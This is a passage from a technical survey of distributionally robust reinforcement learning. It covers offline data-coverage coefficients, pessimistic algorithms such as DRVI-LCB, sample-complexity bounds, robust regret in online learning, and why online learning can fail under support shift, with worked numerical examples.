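| Ordinary clipped coverage | C_clip = max of min{d*(s,a), 1/S}/d_b(s,a) | the optimal policy | nominal |
| Robust partial coverage | C_avg = max over P of Σ d*_P(s,a)²/d_b(s,a) | the optimal robust policy | the whole uncertainty set |
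| Robust clipped coverage | C_rob = max over P and (s,a) of min{d*_P(s,a), 1/S}/d_b(s,a) | the optimal robust policy | the whole uncertainty set |

In a task with a fixed horizon, each coefficient also takes the largest value over the H steps. The sum in C_avg equals the average of the ratio d*_P/d_b over the state-action pairs the policy visits under P, so C_avg never exceeds the largest unclipped ratio. Under either robust coefficient, the data need not cover actions that the optimal robust policy never takes. When the data are spread evenly over all SA pairs, C_rob is at most A, which gives the same factor SA as in the generative model setting.

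The ratio in these coefficients has two sources, which a simple factorisation separates:

d*_P / d_b = (d*_P / d*_nominal) · (d*_nominal / d_b).

The first factor is a ratio that measures the mismatch between two environments under one policy. C_vr, the coefficient used for online learning, is the largest value of this ratio over all policies. The second factor is ordinary coverage, which measures the mismatch between two policies in one environment. If the optimal robust policy collected the dataset, there is no mismatch between policies, but the mismatch between environments can still be too large.

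### A detour the data rarely contain

Suppose a delivery robot meets a closed road in 0.1% of nominal episodes and has to take a detour. On the detour it chooses between two turns, one of which leads to the goal and a reward of 1. In the worst case the road is closed in 10% of episodes, which a KL set of radius 0.37 allows. The behaviour policy drives as the optimal robust policy would, so the data contain the detour and the correct turn in 0.1% of episodes. Both are therefore 100 times as frequent in the worst case as in the data.

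The learner must find a policy whose robust value is within ε = 0.01 of the best. Since a mistake in the detour counts with weight 0.1, the learner has to estimate the value of the turn there to within 0.1, which takes on the order of 100 visits. At one visit per thousand episodes, that is 100,000 episodes. If 10% of the episodes had included the detour, 1,000 would have been enough. An ordinary learner with the same ε could ignore the detour, because in the nominal environment even the wrong turn lowers the value by only 0.001.

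With ten states, C_rob is 100. With a hundred, clipping reduces it to 10, but the sample bound multiplies C_rob by the number of states, S, so the product is 1,000 either way. C_avg is about 11 in both cases, because it averages the detour's bad ratio with the good ratios elsewhere.

If the data never include the detour, they look the same whether the left turn or the right turn is correct. A learner that always turns left loses 0.1 in one of these cases, and one that tosses a coin loses 0.05 in both. No learner can guarantee a loss below 0.05, however many episodes the data contain. The learned policy can still be useful despite the infinite coefficient, because only the 10% of worst-case episodes that reach the detour are affected.

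The possible causes of zero coverage depend on the uncertainty set. KL and chi-square sets add no new transitions, so a missing pair means that the behaviour policy never took some action that the optimal robust policy would take, and a more varied behaviour policy would have covered the pair. Under a TV set, no policy may be able to reach the missing state in the nominal environment, in which case only data that start from other states can cover it. Shi and Chi's definition allows for this, since the starting states in the data may differ from those in the task.

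### Shi and Chi's algorithm

The algorithm, DRVI-LCB, is robust value iteration for KL sets with a penalty for scarce data. The version for a fixed horizon starts from K recorded episodes and first makes the transitions behave like independent samples, which transitions from one episode are not. It splits the episodes into two halves and counts how often each state occurs at each step in the second half. It subtracts 10√(n·log(HS/δ)) from each count n, then randomly draws at most that many transitions for that state and step from the first half. The number of samples it keeps is then independent of where those samples led. With H = 10, S = 10 and δ = 0.05, a state visited fewer than about 760 times at a given step in the second half keeps no data for that step. The subsampling is there to make the proof work, and Shi and Chi took it from earlier work on ordinary offline learning.

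From the remaining transitions, the learner estimates P̂ as in the plug-in method. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, with

Q̂_h(s,a) = max{ r_h(s,a) + min Σ P(s′)V̂_{h+1}(s′) − b_h(s,a), 0 },

where the minimum ranges over the KL set of radius ρ around P̂. The values V̂ and the policy follow from Q̂ as before, and the only new term is the penalty,

b_h(s,a) = min{ c·(H/ρ)·√( log(KHS/δ) / (P̂_min(s,a)·N_h(s,a)) ), H }.

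N_h(s,a) is the number of samples of the pair (s,a) at step h, P̂_min(s,a) is the pair's smallest positive estimated transition probability, and c is a constant. A pair with no samples gets the full penalty H, which lowers its value to zero or, at most, to its immediate reward.

The form of the penalty follows from the one-dimensional formula for the KL minimum, which contains λ times the logarithm of an average. The logarithm turns a relative error in that average into an absolute error. After N draws, the estimated probability of an outcome with true probability p has a relative error of about 1/√(pN). Multiplying this error by H/ρ, the upper bound on λ, gives the penalty. The penalty in ordinary offline learning needs no 1/√p factor, because a plain average doesn't magnify the error in a rare outcome.

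With high probability, the penalty makes Q̂ an underestimate, so the data need to cover only the optimal robust policy, π*. The learner picks a different policy only if that policy's underestimated value is at least as high as that of π*. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the algorithm underestimates π*, which is at most twice the sum of the penalties incurred by following π*. Actions that π* never takes add nothing to this sum, however poorly the data cover them.

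The same argument shows why the coverage condition includes every environment in the uncertainty set, not only the worst-case environment of π*. The sum is weighted by the visits of π* in the environment that is worst for the *estimated* values V̂. That environment depends on the random data, so it can't be known in advance.

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on the gambler's problem, with a target balance of 50, up to 100 bets and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. With 100 samples for every state-action pair and step, it came closer to the best robust value than the same method without the penalty, from every starting balance. That test has no gaps in coverage, so it mainly shows that the penalty helps when data are scarce. A second test used whole episodes from a policy that bet at random, and the penalty again helped most when there were few episodes. The robust policies won more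 often than the non-robust optimum when the coin's probability of heads fell below about 0.5, and less often when it was near 0.6.

### Why pessimism enters twice

DRVI-LCB lowers its estimates both by taking the minimum over the uncertainty set and by subtracting a penalty. Both are needed because they protect against different errors. Suppose a state-action pair occurs once in the data and that transition reached the goal. The estimate P̂ then puts all its probability on the goal, and the KL set around it contains no other distribution at any radius. The robust minimum is therefore the value of certain success, even though it is based on one observation, and only the penalty corrects for the missing data. With a million observations, the penalty is almost zero, but the deployment environment may still differ from the nominal one, and only the minimum protects against that difference.

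Blanchet and colleagues turned this into a general principle, double pessimism. Their algorithm first forms a confidence region, the collection of all transition probabilities that fit the data well enough. It then values a policy π by two nested minima:

The objective J(π) is the lowest return of the policy π under any model P′ in the uncertainty set around any model P in the confidence region, or J(π) = min over P in the confidence region of [ min over P′ in the uncertainty set around P of the return of π under P′ ].

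The outer minimum accounts for uncertainty about the nominal environment, and the set it is taken over shrinks as data accumulate. The inner minimum accounts for the change of environment, over a set whose radius stays fixed at ρ. The learner picks the policy with the largest J.

With TV sets, the two minima can be combined into one. If the data place the true distribution at a state-action pair within TV distance 0.05 of the estimate and ρ is 0.3, the set of radius 0.35 around the estimate contains every distribution the policy must be robust to. KL sets can't be combined this way, because KL violates the triangle inequality and a KL set excludes any distribution with outcomes missing from the estimate.

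The nested form is more general than a penalty because it needs no count for each state. It therefore extends to infinite state spaces, where several other robust offline methods, including robust fitted Q-iteration, rely on full coverage. It is also harder to compute. The confidence region limits the average error over the dataset, so the error allowed at one state-action pair depends on the errors at the others, and planning one step at a time no longer solves the problem exactly. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) objects to a similar method for ordinary offline learning on the same grounds, since the max-min problem can be NP-hard without a structure that separates the pairs.

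### Upper and lower bounds

The table gives the bounds as numbers of episodes for a fixed horizon H, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. P*_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability under the optimal robust policy.

| Result | Uncertainty set | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and Chi, sufficient | KL, any ρ | S·C_rob·H⁴/(P*_min ρ²ε²) |
| Shi and Chi, necessary | KL, ρ at most 1/(20H) | S·C_rob·H³/ε² |
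| Shi and Chi, necessary | KL, ρ between log(1/P*_min) − 6 and log(1/P*_min) − 5 | S·C_rob·H²/(P*_min ρ²ε²) |
| Blanchet and colleagues, sufficient | TV | S²A·C_avg·H⁴/ε² |
| Blanchet and colleagues, sufficient | KL | S²A·C_avg·H⁴·exp(2H/λ₀)/(ρ²ε²) |

For discounted tasks, Shi and Chi prove bounds of the same form, with transitions in place of episodes and 1/(1−γ) in place of H. For their KL bound, Blanchet and colleagues assume that λ in the KL formula stays above some λ₀. They note that the exponential could be replaced by factors that depend on the rarest pair and the rarest transition.

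Shi and Chi's upper and lower bounds both contain the factor S·C_rob/ε², which settles how the number of samples needed depends on coverage. The dependence on other factors remains open. At large radii the bounds differ by a factor of H², and at small radii the upper bound grows without limit as ρ shrinks to zero. Wang and colleagues' later KL bounds for a generative model avoid this problem. Shi and Chi's lower bounds also hold only for small ε and horizons of at least 2e⁸ (about 6,000) steps, so they don't apply to short tasks.

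Whatever the target accuracy, the upper bound also requires the amount of data, K, to exceed about 1/(d_min·P_min), where d_min is the share of the data from the rarest state-action pair that the behaviour policy visits, and P_min is the probability of the rarest transition from any such pair. Oddly, this minimum is higher for a behaviour policy that tries an irrelevant action once in a million steps than for one that never tries it.

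For the detour example with H = 2, the upper bound is about 10¹² episodes. The rough count was 100,000, but it covered only the choice of turn. Most of the difference comes from P*_min and ρ², which are applied in the proof at every pair as if the rarest transition occurred there. The bound is better evidence of how the data requirement grows with the coverage ratio than of how much data to collect.

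Shi and Chi's bound was still a large improvement on earlier work. With full coverage, C_rob is at most A, and their discounted bound becomes SA/(P*_min(1−γ)⁴ρ²ε²). The first bound for offline learning with KL sets, from 2021, had S² instead of S and also included the exponential factor found in the other early KL bounds.

### Whether the data can show their own coverage

A user would like to compute C_rob before trusting a learned policy. The denominator, d_b, is easy to estimate by counting. The numerator depends on the optimal robust policy's visits under transition probabilities centred on the nominal environment. The learner is still trying to find that policy and doesn't know that environment.

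More data of the same kind may not help determine whether the coefficient is finite. Suppose the records never contain a certain drug at a certain stage of an illness. If the drug is useless, the optimal robust policy never prescribes it, and the coefficient is finite. If the drug is the best treatment, the coefficient is infinite. The records would be the same in both cases, so no test on them can tell which is true.

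Full coverage, unlike the weaker conditions, doesn't depend on the optimal policy. If every state-action pair has a share of at least d_min, then C_rob is at most 1/(S·d_min), and a user with a list of all states and actions can check the counts. The weaker conditions require less data, but the user usually has to assume them or argue for them from knowledge of how the data was generated. For example, a hospital might know that its doctors prescribe every treatment worth considering.

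In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends estimating proxies for coverage and withholding deployment when they look poor. These proxies can reveal gaps in the data at states the learned policy visits, but they can't rule out a better policy that visits other states.

Pessimism partly protects against poor coverage. Once the dataset exceeds the minimum size, the value that DRVI-LCB computes for its policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on that policy's robust value, even when coverage is poor. Good coverage is needed only to guarantee that the policy is near-optimal. Without it, the bound may be low and the policy far from the best.

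### Worst-case optimisation when the environment stays the same

Ordinary offline learning, where the policy is deployed in the nominal environment itself, can also use uncertainty sets. The learner still doesn't know that environment exactly, so Panaganti and colleagues solve a robust problem around the estimate P̂ instead of penalizing the reward.

The computation looks the same as in robust learning, but the radius ρ has a different meaning. When the set guards against a changed environment, an engineer chooses ρ based on how much the deployment environment may differ, and more data do not change it. When the set guards against estimation error, ρ must depend on the number of samples at each state-action pair. For TV, it is of order √(S/n) after n samples, so it goes to zero as data accumulate and the learned policy approaches the ordinary optimum. With a fixed ρ, the policy would stay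 cautious however much data was collected. But a radius that shrinks with the data does not protect against a real environment that differs from the nominal one.

The method of Panaganti and colleagues needs about S²C*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions and requires coverage of the optimal policy only in the nominal environment. This is S/(1−γ) times the best possible rate for ordinary offline learning. The extra factor of S arises because the uncertainty set must contain the true distribution over next states, which is harder to estimate than the single average that value iteration uses. In their simulations, the method performed as well as reward penalties when coverage was partial and better when it was full, so the weaker bound doesn't imply worse performance.

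### Coverage results from 2026

The cleanest recent result concerns contextual bandits, tasks with a single decision: a context arrives, the learner acts and receives a reward. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, let both the mix of contexts and the rewards change at deployment. They measure the changes by optimal transport, which assigns a cost to moving probability from one context to another. Their coefficient is

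C = max over P of Σ P(x)/√P⁰(x) · Σ π*(a|x)/√π_b(a|x),

where x is a context, P⁰ the nominal mix of contexts, P a mix in the uncertainty set, π* the optimal robust policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The loss after n samples is of order C·√(log(XA/δ)/n), with X the number of contexts, and a lower bound matches it up to constants. The number of samples therefore grows with C².

If the detour is a context with nominal share 0.001 and worst-case share 0.1, and the behaviour policy always acts as π* does, C² is about 16, compared with about 1 without any shift. This increase is much smaller than the 100-fold increase in the detour's share because C adds up the contributions of all contexts, and the well-covered main road still makes up 90% of the worst case. The factor of 100 applies only to the detour's part of the requirement.

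Like TV, optimal transport can move probability onto any context. C is therefore finite only if every context can occur in the data, including those with zero nominal probability. But the data need to cover only the actions that π* takes. A simulation supports this last point. When Luong and colleagues made a bad action rarer in the data while keeping C fixed, the average loss fell by 4% to 8%.

They also applied the method to a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, learning a policy from most of the countries and testing it on four others. The estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months was 43.4% under the robust policy and 36.3% under the policy from the same pessimistic learner with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. Both learners penalise scarce data, so the comparison isolates the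 effect of pessimism about the environment. The comparison used 2,002 test patients and a policy class that capped the use of heparin. Without a constraint that links the contexts, such as this cap, the best action in each context is the same for every mix of contexts, so the context radius would change the guarantee but not the policy.

Bahrami and colleagues study a relative of the KL problem with many steps. Their learner replaces the average value of the next state by −(1/β)·log Σ P(s′)e^(−βV(s′)), which for positive β gives extra weight to bad outcomes. This is the KL formula with λ fixed at 1/β and the constant term dropped. Their pessimistic algorithm needs, for small ε, about

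S·C_clip/(d*_min(1−γ)²β²ε²) · (e^(β/(1−γ)) + e^(−β/(1−γ)) − 2)

transitions. The coefficient C_clip covers only nominal visits, but the bound pays for the emphasis on bad outcomes in two other places. One is d*_min, the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. The other is the exponential. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the terms in β make the requirement about six times what it is as β approaches zero, and with γ = 0.99 about 10¹⁸ times. A lower bound confirms that the exponential growth is unavoidable. It doesn't contain d*_min, so whether the data requirement really depends on the least-visited state is still open.

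## Online interaction: robust regret and the risks of exploration

An online learner starts with no data and can collect it only by running policies in the nominal environment. In each episode k, it chooses a policy π_k, follows it for H steps from the initial state s₁ and records every transition. It then updates its estimates before the next episode. After K episodes it has KH transitions, all from states that its own policies reached.

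Papers count this experience in different units. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) counts episodes. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) counts transitions, which gives a number H times larger for the same amount of training.

### Robust regret

Both papers judge a learner by its robust regret,

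Regret(K) = Σ over k of [ V*(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁) ],

where V^{π_k} is the robust value of the policy run in episode k and V* is the best robust value of any policy. No term is negative. If the sum grows in proportion to K, the learner goes on running policies that fall short by a fixed amount on average. If it grows like √K, the average shortfall shrinks to zero.

A learner can't measure its robust regret directly from the returns it observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can estimate a policy's value by averaging returns over many episodes. A robust value is the expected return in an environment the learner never enters, so the learner has to calculate it from estimated transition probabilities.

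For example, an agent might choose between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. Route B gives 9 or 7 with equal probability, an average of 8. In the worst case within a KL set of radius 1.07, the probability that A gives nothing rises to 5/6, and B always gives 7. The robust values are therefore 2 for A and 7 for B.

A hundred episodes on A earn about 200 more reward in training than a hundred on B, but they incur a robust regret of 500 because each one falls 5 short of the best robust value. A hundred episodes on B incur no robust regret but an ordinary regret of 200. Each episode moved from A to B lowers robust regret by 5 and raises ordinary regret by 2, so no learner can keep both low for long.

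An ordinary learner settles on A, and its robust regret grows by 5 per episode forever. A learner that plans for the worst case soon switches to B, even if it starts on A, provided it already knows B. Until A first fails, no model in the KL set around the estimate includes failures, so A seems to be worth 12. The first failure comes on the sixth trip on average. The estimated failure probability is then almost certain to exceed 1.5%, the level above which A's robust value drops below 7. The learner switches to B with a robust regret of about 30, which then stops growing.

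### Four kinds of exploration risk

"Exploration risk" covers several losses. A learner may lose reward in the training environment while it tries inferior actions. It may run interim policies that would do badly in the worst case if deployed. It may cause physical harm, such as a broken gripper or an injured patient. Or it may never see a state that matters at deployment. Which of these can happen depends on how the learner gets its data.

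| Risk | Online interaction | Generative model | Offline dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lost in the training environment | Yes | No | No further loss; the behaviour policy already bore it |
| Worst-case loss of interim policies, if deployed | Yes | No, since the learner runs no policies | No, since the learner runs no policies |
| Physical harm while exploring | Yes, if the training environment is a physical system | No, if the model is software | No further harm after data collection |
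| Never seeing a state that matters | Yes | No, since the learner can sample every state | Yes, and the learner cannot fill the gap |

Robust regret measures the worst-case loss of interim policies. This loss does not occur during training, because every training episode runs in the nominal environment. It matters if someone stops the training early and deploys the current policy, or if the environment can change between episodes. In the second case, the total expected return over K episodes is at least K·V*(s₁) minus the robust regret, whichever members of the uncertainty set occur. For example, 100 episodes on route B guarantee a total expected return of at least 700, compared with 200 for route A. The guarantee applies to the policies actually run. A change during training would also corrupt the learner's estimates, which assume that all the data come from one environment.

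Ghosh and colleagues motivate robust regret by the need to control worst-case outcomes during learning, and note that unsafe exploration in a real environment is often unacceptable. But low robust regret does not prevent unsafe exploration. A robot whose policy has the best robust value but breaks its gripper once in a thousand episodes has zero robust regret, unless the rewards penalize the damage. Route A, by contrast, has high robust regret but may be harmless. Even when the rewards penalize harm, a bound on total regret over many episodes still allows a few disastrous ones.

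A missing state affects robust regret indirectly. In the earlier detour example, a learner that would take the wrong turn adds 0.1 to its robust regret in every episode, but it loses almost nothing in training because it rarely reaches the detour. None of its actions can make the road close more often.

### From low regret to a good final policy

A user usually wants one policy at the end, and a standard argument called online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a guarantee for such a policy. The learner picks one of its K policies uniformly at random, and its expected shortfall is Regret(K)/K. If the regret is at most √(CK) for some constant C, the expected shortfall is at most √(C/K), which is at most ε once K reaches C/ε². Lu and colleagues use this conversion for OPROVI-TV, where C is of order min{H, 1/ρ}·H²SA.

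The learner picks at random from the policies it ran because a regret bound limits only their average shortfall, so the last policy may be one of the bad ones. If policy A has a shortfall of 5 and policy B has none, a learner that runs A in 20 of 100 episodes and B in the other 80 has a regret of 100 and an average shortfall of 1. A random pick returns B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. The user can avoid depending on a single draw by drawing a new policy at the start of every deployed episode. In every environment in the set, the expected return is then at most Regret(K)/K below the best robust value. A learner that can compute reliable lower bounds on its policies' robust values could instead return the policy with the highest bound.

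Going the other way, from a good final policy to low regret, is less efficient. Suppose a learner can find a policy with shortfall √(C/N) after N episodes of pure exploration. If it then runs that policy for the rest of the K episodes, its regret is of order N + K·√(C/N), which is smallest when N is of order K^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a million episodes then give a regret of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret grows like √K. To keep regret low, a learner therefore has to improve its policies while it explores.

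Regret isn't a natural measure for learning from a generative model or an offline dataset. With a generative model, the learner samples state-action pairs directly and doesn't run a policy to get its data. It could compute an interim policy after every thousand samples and add up the shortfalls, but the total would depend on how often it did so. With an offline dataset, the behaviour policy may have been poor, but the learner had no influence on it. Sample complexity can be measured in all three settings.

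### Early algorithms that assumed exploration

The first papers on online robust learning did not ask the learner to explore. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, update a table of Q values after every transition, while a fixed behaviour policy chooses the actions. Their uncertainty set assumes that the next state follows the nominal probabilities with probability 1−ρ and an arbitrary distribution with probability ρ. In terms of rewards, the update is

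Q(s,a) ← (1−η)·Q(s,a) + η·[ r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ)·V(s′) + γρ·V_min ],

where η is the step size, s′ is the observed next state and V_min is the lowest current value of any state. The method needs no estimate of the transition probabilities and no more memory than ordinary Q-learning.

The guarantee requires about 1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵ε²) transitions, plus a term for how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. μ_min is the share of time that the behaviour policy spends at its rarest state-action pair. The theorem assumes that the behaviour policy keeps returning to every pair, so the difficulty of reaching rare states appears in the bound as a small μ_min. In the corridor of 20 rooms, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the first room, a uniformly random policy spends about one step in two million on each action in the last room. The first term is then about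 two million times 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) transitions. Wang and Zou used a uniformly random behaviour policy in all their experiments, on small tasks such as Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) and Cart-Pole (balancing a pole).

"Online" in their title means that the algorithm processes one transition at a time. The estimates converge to the best robust values, but the behaviour policy never changes, so its robust regret grows linearly unless it was optimal from the start.

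Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, treat large state spaces by approximating the value function as a weighted sum of features. They assume that for every policy π there is an exploration policy π_e that visits every state and satisfies

γ·P(s′|s, π(s)) ≤ β·P⁰(s′|s, π_e(s))

for some β below 1, for all states s and s′ and every P in the uncertainty set, where P⁰ is the nominal environment. Any transition that can happen in the worst case must then also happen in training under π_e, so the worst case can't lead to a state that training never reaches.

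The condition is stricter than it looks, because dividing by γ shows that every worst-case probability must be less than 1/γ times the matching training probability. That limit is 1.11 when γ = 0.9 and 1.01 when γ = 0.99. Every distribution in the set therefore lies within TV distance 1−γ of the one that π_e generates. A set in which a rare road closure becomes common would violate the condition unless π_e could make closures common in training. Panaganti and Kalathil concede that the assumption appears restrictive, but they need it to prove that their updates converge.

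### The trap of fixed caution

A learner with no given exploration policy can fail if it repeatedly computes and runs the most cautious policy that fits its data, as Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) show in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their agent keeps a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities and plans by valuing each action at a quantile of the expected next value across that posterior. At the 0.1 quantile, for example, the true expected next value exceeds the one used in planning with probability about 0.9.

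Here the agent is uncertain about the true environment, in which it both learns and earns its reward. The environment does not shift at deployment, and enough data would remove the uncertainty.

In their example, the environment is good with probability μ and bad otherwise. A safe action gives a reward of c and leaves the agent in the same state. A test action gives no reward and leads to one of two states, and the state reached reveals whether the environment is good or bad. From there the agent can take the safe action forever or take a gamble, which leads to a reward of 1 on every later step in the good environment and 0 in the bad one.

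Let γ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and μ = 0.8. Repeating the safe action forever is worth 5. Testing first is worth 8.1 in the good environment and 4.5 in the bad one, where the agent loses one step and then returns to the safe action. The average is 7.4, so testing is better. An agent that plans with the 0.1 quantile values the gamble at zero, because the bad environment has probability 0.2, which is above 0.1. It therefore expects to play safe even after the test, values the test at 4.5 and chooses the safe action. That action has the same result in both environments, so the posterior doesn't change and the agent never tests. If the environment is good, the regret after T steps is T(γ²−c)/(1−γ), or 310 after a hundred steps.

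Caution is only part of the cause. The planner also does not account for how the test will change its beliefs. With μ = 0.6, an agent that plans with the average of the two environments values the test at 4.86 and also stays with the safe action, although testing and then acting on the result is worth 6.7. Experiments in RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, are consistent with this explanation. Song and colleagues ran agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With ten states, all three stayed near the start and their regret grew almost linearly, even though the 0.5 quantile is close to neutral. With six states, the 0.5 agent reached the far end more often than the 0.1 agent.

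Caution did help where mistakes had serious consequences. In a version of Frozen Lake with a shortcut that usually ended in a hole, agents with fixed quantiles had lower regret than one that acted on a random draw from its posterior. The 0.3 quantile generally beat 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3. Song and colleagues therefore start with a low quantile and raise it over time, fastest for the actions the agent has tried least. Their bound on the regret, averaged over the prior, grows like √T.

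In robust learning, always choosing the safe action could be correct. If the deployment environment might be either the good or the bad one, testing guarantees only 4.5, while playing safe guarantees 5. The safe policy is then the robust optimum and has no robust regret. However, an agent can get stuck if it always plays safe instead of collecting data that it could collect.

### Optimism about missing data, pessimism about change

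An online robust algorithm can treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently within one update. Lu and colleagues plan backwards from the last step with an update of the form

Q̄_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + min Σ P(s′)V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s,a),

which they cap at the largest possible robust value. The update is almost the same as in the offline algorithm DRVI-LCB. The minimum again guards against a change of environment, and b_h(s,a) again shrinks as data accumulate. But here b_h(s,a) is a bonus instead of a penalty, since an online learner can go back and check a doubtful action.

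Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 in 90% of trips and to a state worth 0 otherwise. With a TV set of radius 0.3, the worst case lowers the success rate to 60%, so the robust value is 6. Another action has a known robust value of 7. With a bonus of 10/√n after n trips, the first action scores about 8 after 25 trips and 7 after 100, when the learner gives it up. These trips add about 100 to the robust regret, one unit each. Without the bonus, a failure on the first trip would give the action a score of 0, and the learner would never try it again, even if its true robust value were higher than the other action's.

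*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), combines bonuses and worst-case updates in a tree search. Here "online" means simulating episodes from the agent's current state, so the method needs a simulator. After n simulations, the error in that state's estimated value falls like 1/√n, as in ordinary tree search.

Song and colleagues object that bonuses are largest at the start, when they can outweigh the worst-case part of the estimate, so the first policies a learner runs may not be robust at all. A regret bound allows this because poor early episodes add only a limited amount to the total regret over many episodes. The lack of robustness matters if the user may have to deploy one of those early policies.

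A more serious difficulty appears in the proof that optimism keeps regret low. With high probability, Q̄ is at least as high as the true robust value, so the shortfall of the policy π_k is at most V̄(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁). Expanding this difference one step at a time bounds it by about twice the sum of the bonuses along an episode. In ordinary learning, that episode follows the nominal transition probabilities. If the bonuses along it are large, the learner is about to visit states where it has little data, and the data it collects there will shrink the bonuses.

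In robust learning, the episode in this bound follows the worst-case environment of π_k, but the learner still visits states in the nominal one. A state that is common in the worst case but rare in training therefore keeps a large bonus for a long time, or forever if training never reaches it. Lu and colleagues prove that in such cases no algorithm can avoid regret that grows linearly with K.

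## Why purely online robust learning can fail

Suppose a warehouse robot learns in a simulator that models its gripper as perfect. In the real warehouse, the robot may drop one box in ten, and it then has to choose between picking the box up and calling for help. No exploration strategy can prepare it for that choice, because no action in the simulator makes a box fall.

### The argument

An online learner collects data only from states that its policies reach in the nominal environment. But a policy's robust value also depends on its actions in states that it reaches only in the worst-case environment, and a total-variation (TV) uncertainty set allows such states. Lu and colleagues call this problem the curse of support shift.

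Two nominal environments can agree in every state that training episodes can reach, even if picking up the box after a drop is better in one and calling for help is better in the other. Whatever policies the learner runs and however many episodes it collects, its data has the same distribution in both environments. The learner is therefore equally likely to choose any given policy in both, although a different policy is best in each.

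The argument requires that the choice of action after a drop matters. If a dropped box always shattered and left no more reward to collect, every later action would be equally good. The argument also requires that the learner can tell the environments apart only from what happens after a drop. A learner that knew boxes on the floor behave like boxes on a shelf might rule out one environment from what it had seen on the shelves. The tabular setting excludes such knowledge because it treats each state's transitions as unrelated to every other state's.

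This argument fails for ordinary learning because the return in the nominal environment depends only on the states that environment reaches. A wrong action in any other state does not lower that return, so an ordinary learner can have an optimal policy without having learned which action to take after a drop.

### Two states and three steps

Lu and colleagues turn the argument into a lower bound with a small example. It has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a bad state, which gives 0. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In the nominal environment, the agent never leaves the good state. From the bad state at step 2, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. Two versions of the problem differ only in which action has probability p.

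Let ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. At step 2, the worst case moves probability 0.1 from the good next state to the bad one, whichever state the agent is in. The good state is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the better action and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with the other. At step 1, the worst case again sends the agent to the bad state with probability 0.1, so the robust value from the start is

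1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × (value of the bad state) = 2.71 + 0.1 × (value of the bad state).

| | Better action in the bad state | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Robust value of the bad state at step 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Robust value from the start | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Return in every training episode | 3 | 3 |

A wrong choice lowers the robust value by ρ(p − q) = 0.04 per episode, but the training return is 3 under every policy. Even after a million episodes, the learner can't tell the two versions apart, because in both it sees the agent stay in the good state every episode.

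Suppose the learner's policy takes the first action in the bad state with probability x in a given episode. Its expected loss is 0.04(1 − x) in the version where the first action is better and 0.04x in the other. These losses add up to 0.04. Since x can't depend on the version, the expected robust regrets in the two versions add up to 0.04K after K episodes, so at least one of them is at least 0.02K. This bound holds even if the learner knows p, q, ρ and the rewards and has unlimited computing power.

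The general proof relies on a bound on any policy's shortfall. At each state, the bound compares the policy's actions with those of the optimal robust policy and weights the difference by how often the optimal policy visits that state in its own worst-case environment. The weights do not depend on how often a state is visited in the nominal environment. In the example, the bad state at step 2 has weight ρ, although no training episode enters it.

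Lu and colleagues join H copies of the example end to end to show how regret depends on the horizon. The two states at the start of each copy have the same reward and transitions, so it doesn't matter where the previous copy ended, and the losses add up. Ten copies make an episode of 30 steps with an average loss of at least 0.2 in one of the versions. In general, the regret is of order ρHK.

That expression leaves out the factor p − q. The construction requires q to be at least ρ, so p − q is less than 1 − ρ, and the loss shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. This agrees with the earlier finding that the learner needs no transition data at ρ = 1. The largest guaranteed loss for a single copy approaches 0.125 per episode, when ρ and q are both 0.5 and p is almost 1. The best robust value is then about 2.

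### What a few queries would change

With a generative model, the learner can sample directly from the bad state at step 2. Suppose it tries one of the two actions there 20 times and judges that action the better one if at least 15 samples lead to the good state. An action with success probability 0.5 passes this test about 2% of the time, and one with success probability 0.9 fails it about 1% of the time. Twenty queries therefore reduce the expected loss from 0.02 to less than 0.001.

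A learner with a generative model can sample every combination of state, action and step equally, as the plug-in method does, even if it doesn't know which transitions are uncertain. For two states, two actions and two steps that have transitions, 20 samples of each combination make 160 in total. A million online training episodes contain two million transitions, but none of them helps the learner choose an action in the bad state.

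Without such queries, the learner can still limit its loss by choosing each action with equal probability in the bad state. Its robust value is then 2.77 in both versions, 0.02 below the best. Even without knowing p and q, it can work out that the bad state is worth between 0 and 0.9 at step 2, so the robust value of every policy lies between 2.71 and 2.80. A user who accepts ε = 0.02 needs no data, but no number of episodes is enough for any smaller ε.

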